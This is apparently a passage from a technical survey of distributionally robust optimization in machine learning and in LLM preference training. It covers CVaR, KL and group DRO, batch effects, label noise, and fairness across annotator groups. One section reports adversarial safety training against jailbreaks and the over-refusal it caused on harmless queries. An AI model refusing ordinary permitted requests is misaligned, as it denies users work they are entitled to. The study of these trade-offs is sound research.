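It remains to get back from the price to the limit. Any weights within the budget leave some of it unspent, or none, so adding λ times the unspent part to the weighted loss can only raise it. Every price therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The lowest of these bounds equals the worst-case loss exactly:

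min over λ ≥ 0 of λε + λ ln[(1/n) Σ exp(Lᵢ/λ)].

The search is now over one number instead of n weights. The table shows the result for three examples with losses of 0, 3 and 9.

| Budget ε | Price λ | Weights on losses 0, 3 and 9 | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 4 |
| 0.018 | 20 | 0.27, 0.31, 0.42 | 4.72 |
| 0.27 | 5 | 0.11, 0.21, 0.68 | 6.75 |
| 0.85 | 2 | 0.01, 0.05, 0.94 | 8.62 |
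| 1.10 or more | 0 | 0, 0, 1 | 9 |

Increasing the budget ε thus moves the objective from the average loss to the maximum. When ε is small, the worst-case loss is close to the mean plus √(2ε × variance), so the adversary in effect penalizes the model for uneven performance. The variance of the three losses is 14, so for a budget of 0.018 this approximation gives about 4.71, and the exact value is 4.72. Putting all the weight on one of n equally likely examples requires a budget of ln n, which is 1.10 for three examples and 9.2 for ten thousand. A budget that reaches the maximum on a small dataset may therefore barely move the average on a large one.

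### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases. It is also the highest weighted average loss an adversary can reach when it may give each of n examples up to 1/α times its ordinary weight of 1/n. The adversary gives the highest-loss examples the maximum weight, any remaining weight to the next highest, and zero to the rest. With losses of 0, 3 and 9 and α = 1/2, no weight may exceed 2/3, so the adversary puts 2/3 on the 9 and 1/3 on the 3, for a loss of 7. CVaR equals the average loss at α = 1, where the cap forces equal weights, and the maximum loss at α ≤ 1/n, where one example can take all the weight.

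CVaR has a one-number form too:

min over η of η + (1/α) × the average of max(Lᵢ − η, 0).

The best η is the loss that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. In the example it is 3, and the formula gives 3 + 2 × (6/3) = 7.

Under the cap, any subgroup that makes up at least a fraction α of the data could receive all the weight, so its average loss cannot exceed the CVaR. At α = 0.02, this bound covers the medical questions in the opening example and every other subgroup that makes up at least 2% of the data, without anyone having to label the groups. The drawback of covering every such subgroup is that the worst 2% of cases may not correspond to any group that could dominate a real deployment.

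### What a batch does to each adversary

During training, the adversary usually sees only the current batch. The effect of batch size depends on what the adversary does. The table compares two adversaries. The first, from the earlier example of three prompts and three attacks, must use one attack throughout a batch. The second may freely reweight losses of 0, 3 and 9. Each figure is an average over all possible batches of the given size.

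| Batch size | One attack per batch | Free reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 4.83 | 7 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 |

With batches of two, the three possible pairs of prompts give shared-attack losses of 5, 5.5 and 4, and the three possible pairs of losses have maxima of 3, 9 and 9.

Larger batches weaken the shared-attack adversary, because one attack has to work on more examples, but strengthen the reweighting adversary, because it has more examples to shift weight between. In a batch of one, the shared-attack adversary becomes a per-example adversary and the reweighting adversary can do nothing. A developer who changes the batch size to use the hardware better therefore also changes the objective, and needs to know which adversary is being used to tell whether training has become stricter or more lenient.

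Levy, Carmon and colleagues, in *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020), worked out how much weaker a reweighting adversary becomes when it is limited to a batch. They prove that the worst-case loss computed on batches is, on average, no higher than the worst-case loss on the full data. In the one-number form, each worst-case loss is a minimum over η. The full-data loss uses the same η for every example, while each batch loss uses the η that makes that batch's total lowest. The average of these separate minima cannot exceed the minimum for a shared η.

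For losses between 0 and B and batches of n examples, they bound the shortfall as follows, leaving constant factors aside.

| Adversary | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|
| CVaR at level α | B × min(1, 1/√(αn)) |
| Chi-squared budget ρ | B × √((1 + ρ)(ln n)/n) |
| Chi-squared price λ | B²/(λn) |

The chi-squared divergence averages the squared relative changes in weight. A batch of n examples contains, on average, αn examples from the worst fraction α. At α = 0.01, a batch of 64 contains 0.64 of them, and the CVaR bound is uninformative because it allows a shortfall as large as B. Reducing the bound to a tenth of B at the same α requires batches of 10,000.

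The shortfall was much smaller in practice. When Levy and colleagues trained linear classifiers on ImageNet and on a mixture of handwritten and typed digits, it became negligible with batches as small as 10. Their batch methods needed 9 to 36 times less computation than methods that go through the full dataset at every step. This is consistent with the theory, in which the shortfall shrinks as 1/n when losses vary smoothly from case to case. But the pessimistic bounds are essentially exact for all-or-nothing losses, and a catastrophic failure is closer to all-or-nothing than an image classifier's error is.

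If a failure occurs once in 10,000 examples, the chance that a batch of 64 contains it is 1 − 0.9999⁶⁴, or about 0.6%. In the other 99.4% of batches, the adversary puts its weight on whichever ordinary example has the highest loss. Even if the adversary can weight the examples in each batch freely, the failure's average share of the training signal rises only from 0.01% to 0.64%. An adversary with the same freedom over the full dataset would give it 100%.

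Two remedies remove the bias, but neither makes rare examples appear more often. The first keeps a single η for the whole of training and adjusts it gradually, which makes the CVaR objective an ordinary average again. Most batches then contribute nothing, while a few contribute very large updates. In Levy and colleagues' guarantees, the computation this method needs grows as 1/α², compared with 1/α for their own. The second remedy is an unbiased batch estimate, which they also constructed, but its updates varied so much that the biased estimate worked better in practice.

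### Reweighting attacks on language models

WARDEN, the method that *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* introduces, combines per-example attacks with reweighting. A per-example adversary first shifts the vectors representing each harmful request in a batch. WARDEN then applies the KL formula to the resulting losses, so the requests on which the attack worked best get more weight in the parameter update. The formula would break down when λ falls to zero, so a small extra divergence penalty κ takes the place of λ there. One variant solves for the best λ in every batch, while another learns λ slowly alongside the model.

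The experiments added this step to three existing adversarial training methods. CAPO trains a model to prefer safe answers under attack, CAT also includes ordinary conversations to preserve helpfulness, and MixAT adds reworded prompts to the attacks. The models were Zephyr-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. The test used 40 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, in four forms: unmodified, jailbreaks written by people, and two kinds of automated attack. Another 40 simple, harmless queries measured needless refusals and other loss of usefulness. The table gives four of the comparisons.

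| Model and base method | Average attack success, before and after WARDEN | Harmless-query score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.12% → 20.63% | 97.5% → 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.62% → 12.13% | 97.5% → 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.25% → 0% | 100% → 65% |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.25% → 0% | 97.5% → 100% |

The Mistral result is the best evidence for reweighting. Plain requests succeeded 13 times out of 40 instead of 27, and the model remained almost as useful. On Zephyr with CAPO, attack success also fell by nearly half, but the model failed more than half of the harmless queries, so much of the gain may be refusal. The third row has a milder form of the same problem. The fourth row avoids it, but its drop from 1.25% to 0% rests on very few cases, because each of the 40 requests changes a single attack's success rate by 2.5 points.

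On Mistral, attack success was lowest with a budget of about 0.1 and rose again with larger ones, which the paper attributes to too much emphasis on a handful of examples. In a batch of 64, a budget of 0.1 would let one example take at most about 10% of the weight, roughly six times its ordinary share, so the weighting would still be much closer to an average over the batch than to a maximum.

How λ was set mattered even more. Solving for it in every batch gave an attack success rate of about 20.6% on Mistral, learning it gave 36.9%, and fixing it at 5 gave 53.6%. Solving for λ in every batch also made it much lower, so the differences partly reflect the strength of the reweighting, not just whether the adversary chooses afresh for each batch. Fixing λ did worse than training with no reweighting, which gave 44.12%. Either reweighting at the wrong strength does harm, or the results vary a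 lot between training runs.

### Reweighting human preferences

Human comparisons are a natural place to use a reweighting adversary, because the people who provide them may differ from the people who later use the model. Most of this work modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. DPO treats the increase in an answer's log-probability since the start of training as its implied reward. The margin m of a pair is the preferred answer's implied reward minus the other's, multiplied by the same β that weights the divergence penalty in RLHF. The loss is −ln σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and it falls as the margin grows.

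*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) limits the adversary by total variation distance, so it can move at most a share ρ of the total weight between examples. If ρ = 0.2 and three equally weighted examples have losses of 0, 3 and 9, the adversary moves 0.2 of the weight from the first example to the third, which raises the average loss from 4 to 5.8. At ρ = 1, it can put all the weight on the example with the highest loss. The paper follows Levy and colleagues in recomputing the weights for every batch.

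They applied the method to reward models, reinforcement learning and DPO. For the reward models, they trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma model on 400,000 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, where the model has to score the better answer higher in pairs taken from other sources.

| Budget ρ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 72.3 | 72.7 | 72.9 | 61.0 | 56.2 | 54.1 | 46.4 |

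These results show as clearly as any in the literature what happens on real data when one parameter moves the objective from the average to the maximum. The gain at ρ = 0.2 is about the size of the standard error, though accuracy on reasoning rose from 66.8% to 71.4%. At ρ = 1, accuracy drops so far that the reward model does no better than guessing. Part of this drop may come from wasted data, since when one comparison has all the weight in a batch, the model learns nothing from the others.

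DPO tolerated much larger budgets, so a budget that suits one training method can evidently hurt another badly. On new comparisons from the training source, DPO's accuracy rose steadily from 60.9% with no reweighting to 64.5% at ρ = 1. On MT-Bench, a different source, it rose from 61.1% to a peak of 64.4% at ρ = 0.4. On a third set, which tests for helpful, honest and harmless answers, it rose from 69.2% to 70.6% at ρ = 0.8, then dropped to 64.5% at ρ = 1.

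*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two versions of DPO, one with a Wasserstein budget and one with a KL budget. Solving either problem exactly is impractical for a large model, so both versions use approximations. The Wasserstein version adds a penalty for losses that change quickly when the example changes. The KL version uses the exponential weights derived above, with a fixed temperature τ in place of λ.

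In their cleanest experiment, Xu and colleagues created a shift of known size. They trained GPT-2, a small model, on preferences that weighted expressing fear at 0.9 and expressing anger at 0.1, then scored it on mixtures that gave anger increasing weight. Plain DPO did best near the training mixture and declined steadily as the preferences moved away from it, while both robust versions held up across the range.

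The results on general benchmarks are harder to interpret. With an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the KL version raised the instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered the score for multi-step reasoning over stories from 0.44 to 0.36. A one-billion-parameter model trained with plain DPO scored 0.08 in mathematics, higher than the larger model's 0.03 with plain DPO. Plain DPO had probably damaged the larger model, so some of the improvement may come from avoiding that damage.

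Xu and colleagues proved only that, for robust training, the error in the model's parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4) with n comparisons, whereas plain DPO achieves n^(−1/2). At the slower rate, halving the error would take 16 times as much data instead of four times. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2026) proves the faster rate for KL and Wasserstein budgets, assuming that rewards and policies have a simple form and that the data cover all the relevant directions. Its method, DRO-REBEL, builds on an algorithm called REBEL, in which the model writes two answers to a prompt and a reward model scores both. Training adjusts the model until the change in the answers' relative log-probability matches the difference in their scores. The loss is the squared mismatch, and DRO-REBEL's adversary acts on those losses.

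The models were trained on one set of prompts and tested on HH-RLHF, a separate set of human comparisons. A model "wins" a comparison if training has widened the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the other, and no judge reads the model's own answers.

| Eight-billion-parameter Llama model | No adversary | Wasserstein | KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.9% | 74.2% | 75.4% | – |
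| REBEL | 75.0% | 76.9% | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The best robust method beats plain DPO by 5.1 points. REBEL alone accounts for 2.1 of these, leaving 3 points attributable to the adversary. The standard errors are a little over one point.

The adversary can also reweight parts of an answer. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) splits each answer into spans wherever the model gave its next word a probability below 5%, then reweights the spans in a batch. A long solution to a mathematics problem may be routine except for one doubtful step, and a weight on the whole answer emphasises the routine steps too. The chi-squared version of the method minimises the mean of the span losses plus √ρ times their standard deviation.

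Jin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on 10,000 mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems, accuracy was 18.0% without reweighting, 18.6% when the adversary reweighted whole answers and 22.4% when it reweighted spans. The KL version gained less, at 18.8%, and lowered a second model's score on the coding test HumanEval by 2.4 points (Qwen3-8B). Training took about 17% longer. The difference between whole answers and spans is reasonable evidence that the unit matters, but the largest gain is 22 problems in a single training run. They also make no claim about worst-case safety failures.

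### Mislabelled examples and outliers

A reweighting adversary puts more weight on examples with high loss, and an example can have a high loss because it is wrong. Słowik and Bottou's example of bad cameras, discussed earlier, shows how a data source that no model can learn from may dominate training. Preference data have the same problem, since annotators disagree and make mistakes.

With the DPO loss, mislabelled pairs can get most of the weight. If the model favours the better answer by a margin of m but the label is wrong, the loss is −ln σ(−m), which is m higher than with the right label. The KL formula therefore gives the mislabelled pair exp(m/λ) times the weight of a correctly labelled one with the same margin. If 1% of the labels are wrong and the margin is 3 on every pair, the mislabelled pairs get 17% of the weight at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 0.5. The problem gets worse as the model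 improves, because larger margins in favour of the right answers move even more weight to the mislabelled pairs.

The usual response is to limit how far the weights can move. With CVaR at α = 0.1, no example can have more than ten times its original weight, so the 1% of wrong labels can take at most 10% of the total. A fixed KL budget works similarly, and a budget of 0.1 holds the wrong labels to about 8%. Fixing λ, or the temperature τ, gives no such protection. At τ = 0.005, which Xu and colleagues used for some of their models, a difference of only 0.05 in the loss multiplies the weight by about 22,000 if the code follows the published formula. Their models still did well, probably because their labels were unusually clean. A reward model had scored ten answers to each prompt, and the training pairs contained only the best and the worst. The same setting may work less well on comparisons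 made by hurried human annotators.

Caps work only if label errors are rarer than the failures that matter. If 5% of labels are wrong and a dangerous failure occurs in 0.1% of cases, an adversary strong enough to emphasise the failure can use its whole budget on the errors. The losses don't show which examples are errors and which are real failures, so someone has to check the examples that receive the most weight.

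### Hedging against too many kinds of shift

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, object that robust versions of DPO guard against too much. An adversary over the whole preference dataset, including prompts, pairs of answers and labels, can emphasise prompts and answers that rarely occur. The model then performs worse on likely cases in exchange for improvement on irrelevant ones. They argue that developers control how they collect prompts and answers and can reduce that uncertainty by collecting more, whereas more data does not remove disagreement among people.

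DPO-PRO leaves the prompts and answers unchanged and gives each pair of answers its own adversary, which can change only the probability q that people prefer the first answer. With a chi-squared budget ρ, the adversary can move q by up to √(ρq(1 − q)) in the direction that raises the loss. At ρ = 0.1 it can lower a probability of 0.7 to 0.555, but one of 0.99 only to about 0.96. This penalises a model for being confident where people are divided. Separate adversaries also offer an answer to the problem of wrong labels, because no pair gains weight by taking it from another. But the method needs an estimate of q for each pair, and if an annotator is certain and wrong, q is 0 or 1 and the adversary cannot move it.

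To test the method, Kim and colleagues flipped some of the labels in UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons, and trained the small model Phi-3-mini on it. GPT-4o-mini then compared the model's answers with the preferred answers in the dataset. DrDPO is an earlier robust version of DPO. The last column covers three budgets.

| Labels flipped | DPO | DrDPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.8% | 44.9% | 40.3–43.2% |
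| 30% | 36.2% | 38.8% | 33.3–35.2% |
| 60% | 27.0% | 25.5% | 28.0–29.0% |

DPO-PRO wins only in the last row, where the labels are wrong more often than right. With 30% flipped, already a lot of noise, it loses to both alternatives. It did better on a task from a maternal health programme in India, where the model turns instructions such as "focus on young mothers with low incomes" into a formula for allocating telephone calls. The score, measured using formulas that people had written, rose from 5,465 with plain DPO to 5,797 with DPO-PRO at its largest budget, although GPT-4o-mini's ratings of the two were almost the same. On this evidence, the narrower adversary takes less compute and is easier to justify, but it is not clearly better.

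The objection also applies more to some budgets than to others. A Wasserstein adversary can create prompts that nobody has sent, but one that only reweights examples has to use more of its budget to emphasize rarer prompts. Restricting the adversary to labels removes all protection against a change in the mix of prompts, so it would not help the hospital's chatbot.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, make the trade-off precise for a Wasserstein budget r. They bound the extra loss a model suffers after a shift by the sum of three terms. The first is proportional to the distance between the new distribution and the nearest one in the uncertainty set. If the new distribution lies at distance d from the old, this term is proportional to d − r when r is less than d, and zero otherwise. The second is a penalty for robustness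 that grows with r, and the third does not depend on r. Raising r above d therefore only increases the penalty, while setting it below d leaves part of the shift uncovered.

Choosing the right budget therefore requires a rough estimate of the shift's size. In Li and colleagues' comparisons, DRO does better when a developer knows the size of the shift but not its direction. When the developer knows the direction but badly underestimates the size, a method called robust satisficing can do better. It sets an acceptable level of loss and minimises how fast the loss can rise above that level as the distribution shifts. A developer who knows that the next customer is a hospital is in this second position, and could also collect more medical questions.

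## The case for protecting the worst-off group

Developers often choose between two finished models by counting each model's mistakes. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that an adversary free to reweight single examples does not help with this choice, because it ranks models in the same order as the plain average. They propose making the adversary reweight whole groups of examples instead, which can reverse the order.

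### Why free reweighting keeps the order

Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of examples and another on 8%, and the adversary can give any example up to four times its normal weight (the cap behind CVaR at level 0.25). The adversary quadruples the weight of every mistake and reduces the weight of the correct answers to compensate, so the error rates become 20% and 32%. With a KL budget of 0.30, the size of the hospital's shift in the previous section, they become about 29% and 36%.

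The order stays the same because every loss is either 0 or 1. All mistakes look alike to the adversary, and so do all correct answers, so the weight it can move onto the mistakes depends only on how common they are. Write R for a model's ordinary error rate and R_adv for its worst case. The theorem covers KL, chi-squared and the other budgets in their family (f-divergences). If R_adv(θ₁) < 1, then

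R_adv(θ₁) < R_adv(θ₂) exactly when R(θ₁) < R(θ₂).

The condition matters only for very bad models or very large budgets. With a cap of four, the adversary can put all the weight on mistakes once the error rate reaches 25%, so models with error rates of 30% and 40% both get a weighted error of 100%.

Training needs a smooth surrogate loss, because an error count gives no direction for adjusting the parameters. Under a surrogate loss, mistakes have different losses, and reweighting changes what the model learns. Hu and colleagues prove two results about how much this helps. The first assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any function, a differentiable divergence function and a standard classification loss such as cross-entropy. Under these conditions, robust training makes the same decisions as the classifier with the fewest errors on the training distribution, at least wherever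 the adversary puts weight.

The other result holds even with finite data and limited models, provided the loss is differentiable and the output is a single number. Wherever reweighted training can settle, ordinary training with a steeper loss can settle too. A steeper loss grows faster on examples that the model already gets badly wrong. With a KL adversary, for instance, the weight exp(L/λ) multiplies the slope of L, and the product is the slope of λ exp(L/λ). Hu and colleagues conclude that free reweighting harms classifiers more than it helps them, because it makes them sensitive to outliers.

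This conclusion is too strong for some uses. A small model cannot make the best decision everywhere, so the weights still affect which examples it gets right. The ranking theorem also requires every mistake to carry the same penalty. If the penalty is 1 for a rude reply and 1,000 for weapon instructions, the adversary can distinguish between two models with equal error rates. Hu and colleagues also exempt regression, where the training loss is the measure of success.

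### How groups change the order

A model with an overall error rate of 5% may be wrong 1% of the time on nine tenths of the data and 41% of the time on the remaining tenth. A model that is wrong 8% of the time in both groups has a higher overall error rate but a much lower one for the worst-off group.

| What the adversary may do | Errors of 1% and 41% | Errors of 8% in both |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% | 8% |
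| Give any example up to four times its weight | 20% | 32% |
| Give any group up to four times its weight | 17% | 8% |
| Put all the weight on one group | 41% | 8% |

A group adversary that puts more weight on the small group's mistakes must also put more weight on the 59% of answers in that group that are correct. It gains nothing by moving weight between groups against the second model, because both groups have the same error rate.

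Hu and colleagues show that when the chi-squared budget δ is not too large, the worst-case error equals the average error plus √δ times the standard deviation of the groups' error rates, weighted by group size. The first model's standard deviation is 12 percentage points, so its worst-case error exceeds 8% when δ exceeds 1/16. At δ = 1/16, the small group can grow from 10% of the data to 17.5%. A developer who expects the group to stay below 17.5% should keep the first model.

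In their experiments with linear classifiers and a KL budget of 0.5, group reweighting raised ordinary error by similar amounts on two tasks but reduced worst-case error much more on one than on the other. For the first task, they merged the ten handwritten digits into two classes and treated each digit as a group. Group reweighting lowered the worst-case error from 22.6% to 19.9% and raised the ordinary error from 13.3% to 17.3%. On a letter-recognition task with the dataset's own classes as groups, it lowered the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% and raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%. Free reweighting raised the ordinary error on both tasks, and on the digits it also raised the worst-case error over groups.

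### Training against the worst group

Group DRO usually does not limit the adversary, which may choose any mixture of the groups. Since a mixture's loss cannot exceed that of its worst group, the objective is the highest average loss in any group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a training algorithm for this objective that takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

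The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group. At each step it draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by exp(η × loss), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. It then updates the model by an amount proportional to that group's weight. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.2 and 1.2, and η is 0.01. After 100 draws from each, the harder group has 73% of the weight. Changing the weights gradually is more stable than switching to the worst group at every step.

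Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three tasks in which a misleading shortcut works for most examples. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training images show one on land. In CelebA, a model recognises blond hair, but few of the blond people in the training photos are men. In MultiNLI, a model decides whether one sentence contradicts another, and pairs containing words such as "never" are more likely to be contradictions. The table shows accuracy on new examples from the worst group, first with ordinary training and then with group DRO.

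| Regularization | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 60.0% → 76.9% | 41.1% → 41.1% | 65.7% → 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% → 84.6% | 37.8% → 86.7% | – |
| Stopping training early | 6.7% → 86.0% | 25.0% → 88.3% | 66.0% → 77.7% |

With the usual settings, a large network can fit almost every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The adversary then has no high-loss group to emphasise, even though the model still fails on new examples from the small groups. Regularization, which limits how closely a model can fit its training data, makes the groups' losses differ again. Group DRO can then protect the small groups, on which ordinary training does poorly. With early stopping, this protection lowered average accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 points.

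A simpler alternative is to sample all groups equally often. After Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method, equal sampling came within 3.4 points of group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 5.6 on CelebA. On MultiNLI, however, it reached 64.8%, below both ordinary training (66.4%) and group DRO (77.7%). Rare groups are not always hard, so fixed weights can overemphasise them at the expense of the others.

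### Groups of people

The groups can also consist of people who want different things from a model. With enough data, the reward model in RLHF learns the average preference, weighted by how many comparisons each group supplies. If four fifths of the comparisons come from people who prefer answer A to answer B with probability 0.9, and the rest from people who do so with probability 0.1, the reward model learns a probability of 0.74, which matches neither group. Training then pushes the answers both groups receive towards A.

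Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a lower bound on how far a policy trained on one shared reward falls short of a group's ideal policy, assuming rewards that are linear in fixed features. The bound rises as the group's share of the data falls and as its preferences become more distinctive. They also measured the effect on simulated annotators. With two groups of equal size, a shared reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, the model predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than guessing.

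Their method does not need group labels. It starts with several reward models and assigns each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. It then retrains each model on the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise that group's reward. This rule comes from the egalitarian principle in social choice theory, that a society should maximise the utility of its worst-off members.

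The main experiment trained the language model Tulu2-7B on three pairs of groups. The table shows how often the trained model beat the original in comparisons judged by each group's preferences. In the last row, the first group in each pair was ten times as large as the second.

| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5%, 60.0% | 54.5%, 56.0% | 57.8%, 55.6% |
| Shared reward, equal groups | 56.0%, 52.0% | 53.7%, 54.0% | 55.9%, 52.6% |
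| Shared reward, 10 to 1 | 55.1%, 45.1% | 54.0%, 46.0% | 56.0%, 45.0% |

GPT-4 both played the annotators and judged the results. With only 50 test prompts, the standard error of a single win rate is about 7 points, so the same pattern in all three pairs is better evidence than any one figure. The larger groups lost nothing, which suggests that the groups' wishes were compatible. This was true in a smaller experiment, where 80% of the simulated people wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones, because a short positive review satisfies everybody. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, one policy cannot satisfy both.

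Deciding which group is worst off is also difficult because comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant. Adding 5 to all of a group's rewards changes none of its predicted choices, but it may move the group out of last place. The groups therefore need a common zero point. One solution is to measure each group's shortfall from the best policy for that group (its regret), since the constant cancels.

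In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues apply group DRO to DPO and to IPO, a related method that uses a squared loss instead of DPO's logarithmic one. They add the group's name to each prompt and minimise the highest group loss, using weight updates like those of Sagawa and colleagues. A correction for group size stops groups with little data from losing influence.

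Researchers trained Gemma-2B on opinion surveys from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, with between 309 and 712 questions per country. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was a random alternative. Over five runs, the robust version of IPO lowered the highest loss and raised the lowest accuracy among the countries. It gave extra weight to the two countries on which the model was least accurate before preference training.

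Because the prompt names the country, the model can give each country a different answer. Improving the answers for Japan need not worsen those for Egypt, except when the two compete for the model's limited capacity and training time. Chakraborty and colleagues had to find one way to answer everyone, which is harder. A developer who knows who is asking, and can lawfully and fairly act on it, can avoid much of the conflict between groups.

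### When the worst-off group is small

A group with few members supplies few comparisons, so its reward model may be poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, identify this as a key weakness of MaxMin-RLHF, which does badly when the group with the lowest reward is a minority. In that case, the adversary directs training towards the reward the developer knows least about. Their method uses every group's data to learn the traits they share, so a small group's data only have to determine how its preferences differ. It raised win rates by up to 20% over MaxMin-RLHF.

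*PAFO* (2026) trains a reward model on everyone's data and then fine-tunes a copy on each minority group's data. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) instead targets data collection, using stated welfare priorities to choose which comparisons people label. It favours preferences that the current model captures poorly or that the developer considers especially important. An AI model labels the remaining comparisons.

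Small groups also make the weights unreliable. Suppose that 100 groups all have a true error rate of 10% and the developer tests 50 examples from each. About nine times in ten, at least one group will show an error rate of 20% or more by chance, and an adversary with no budget constraint will concentrate on it. *STaR-DRO* (2026) warns that preference datasets are especially prone to this because they often have few observations per group. Its method averages losses over time, gives extra weight only to groups with persistently high losses, and limits how large that extra weight can be.

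Models also overfit small groups more than large ones, so Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Doubling C overcompensated, and the small groups did better at the expense of the large ones.

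### When one group holds the others back

Even with perfect estimates, the worst-group objective can lead to a very bad trade-off. A model with a 40% error rate in both groups ranks higher under this objective than the earlier model with 1% and 41%, because its worst-group error is lower. Choosing it would raise the average error from 5% to 40% and lower the small group's error by only one point.

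A group with unreliable labels can cause the same damage as the bad cameras in Słowik and Bottou's example. If half the labels in one group of yes-or-no questions are wrong at random, no model can do better than 50% on that group, so the objective puts nearly all the weight on it.

A budget on the group weights makes both cases less severe. At the chi-squared budget of 1/16, the model with errors of 1% and 41% has a worst case of 8%, far below the 40% of the model that has the same error on every group. In *Coping with Label Shift via Distributionally Robust Optimisation*, Zhang, Menon and colleagues (2020) similarly use a KL budget on the mix of classes, because they consider it overly pessimistic to prepare for a world consisting only of the worst class. Their image classifier was wrong about 24% of the time on ImageNet overall but about 80% on some classes.

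Ramesh and colleagues concede that their method may lower performance on the average or best group, and offer a parameter that mixes the worst-group objective with the ordinary one. They also report little advantage when groups have equal amounts of data and are about equally hard. A developer can therefore check the groups' losses under ordinary training before deciding whether to use a group adversary.

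### Who chooses the groups

Someone has to define the groups before they can be protected. Hu and colleagues leave the choice to the user and suggest class labels, subcategories, or the time and place of data collection. They reason that examples collected together may become more or less common together. For a chatbot, the groups could be languages, professions or customers. Grouping by language doesn't protect against a shift towards medical questions if every language contains the same share of them.

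A group's average can also hide errors within the group. A group with a 41% error rate may consist of one half with no errors and another half with an 82% error rate. The survey experiment has a similar problem in its data, because Ramesh and colleagues train on each country's most popular answer. If 51% of a country's respondents choose one answer and 49% choose another, the model learns nothing about what the 49% want, however much weight the country has.

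Dividing the groups further helps only up to a point. Ten yes-or-no attributes produce 1,024 combinations, which would leave an average of fewer than five Waterbirds images for each. If every example is its own group, the adversary regains the freedom that made it useless for ranking error rates. Groups therefore need to be large enough to measure and few enough to constrain the adversary, while still separating the cases on which the model behaves differently.

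Failures on altered inputs need a separate fix. *Learning Representations Robust to Group Shifts and Adversarial Examples* (Chiu and Ma, 2022) combines group weights with a per-example adversary that can change each pixel by up to 2 on a scale of 255. The table shows the results for the worst group in CelebA.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.5% | 1.6% |
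| Per-example adversary | 73.0% | 37.7% |
| Group adversary | 86.6% | 5.5% |
| Both | 86.6% | 83.3% |

Neither adversary could replace the other. Group DRO alone gave almost no protection against altered images, and per-example training alone left the worst group performing far worse than the others.

Clustering, as in MaxMin-RLHF, removes the need to name groups, but it finds people who make similar choices, and they may not be the people a model serves badly. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) criticises an earlier method that uses one language model to stand for each community, because the assumption that such a model represents real people is strong and hard to test. The same criticism applies to the MaxMin-RLHF experiments that used GPT-4 to simulate annotators.

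Other methods don't use groups. Sahu and Wells's method is one, and its squared loss is closer to the regression case that Hu and colleagues exempt. *DARC* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and chooses among candidate answers by subtracting a penalty for disagreement from each one's mean score. If three people score one answer 9, 9 and 0 and another 5, 5 and 5, the first has the higher mean, 6 rather than 5. With a penalty of 0.3 times the standard deviation, its score falls to 4.73 and the second answer wins. The penalized score is also the lowest weighted mean possible when the weights on the three people can vary within a chi-squared budget.

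### Groups defined by difficulty

A developer can also group prompts by how often the model currently solves them. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for mathematics problems in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Their baseline is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), in which a model makes several attempts at each prompt and learns from how each attempt's reward compares with the average for that prompt.

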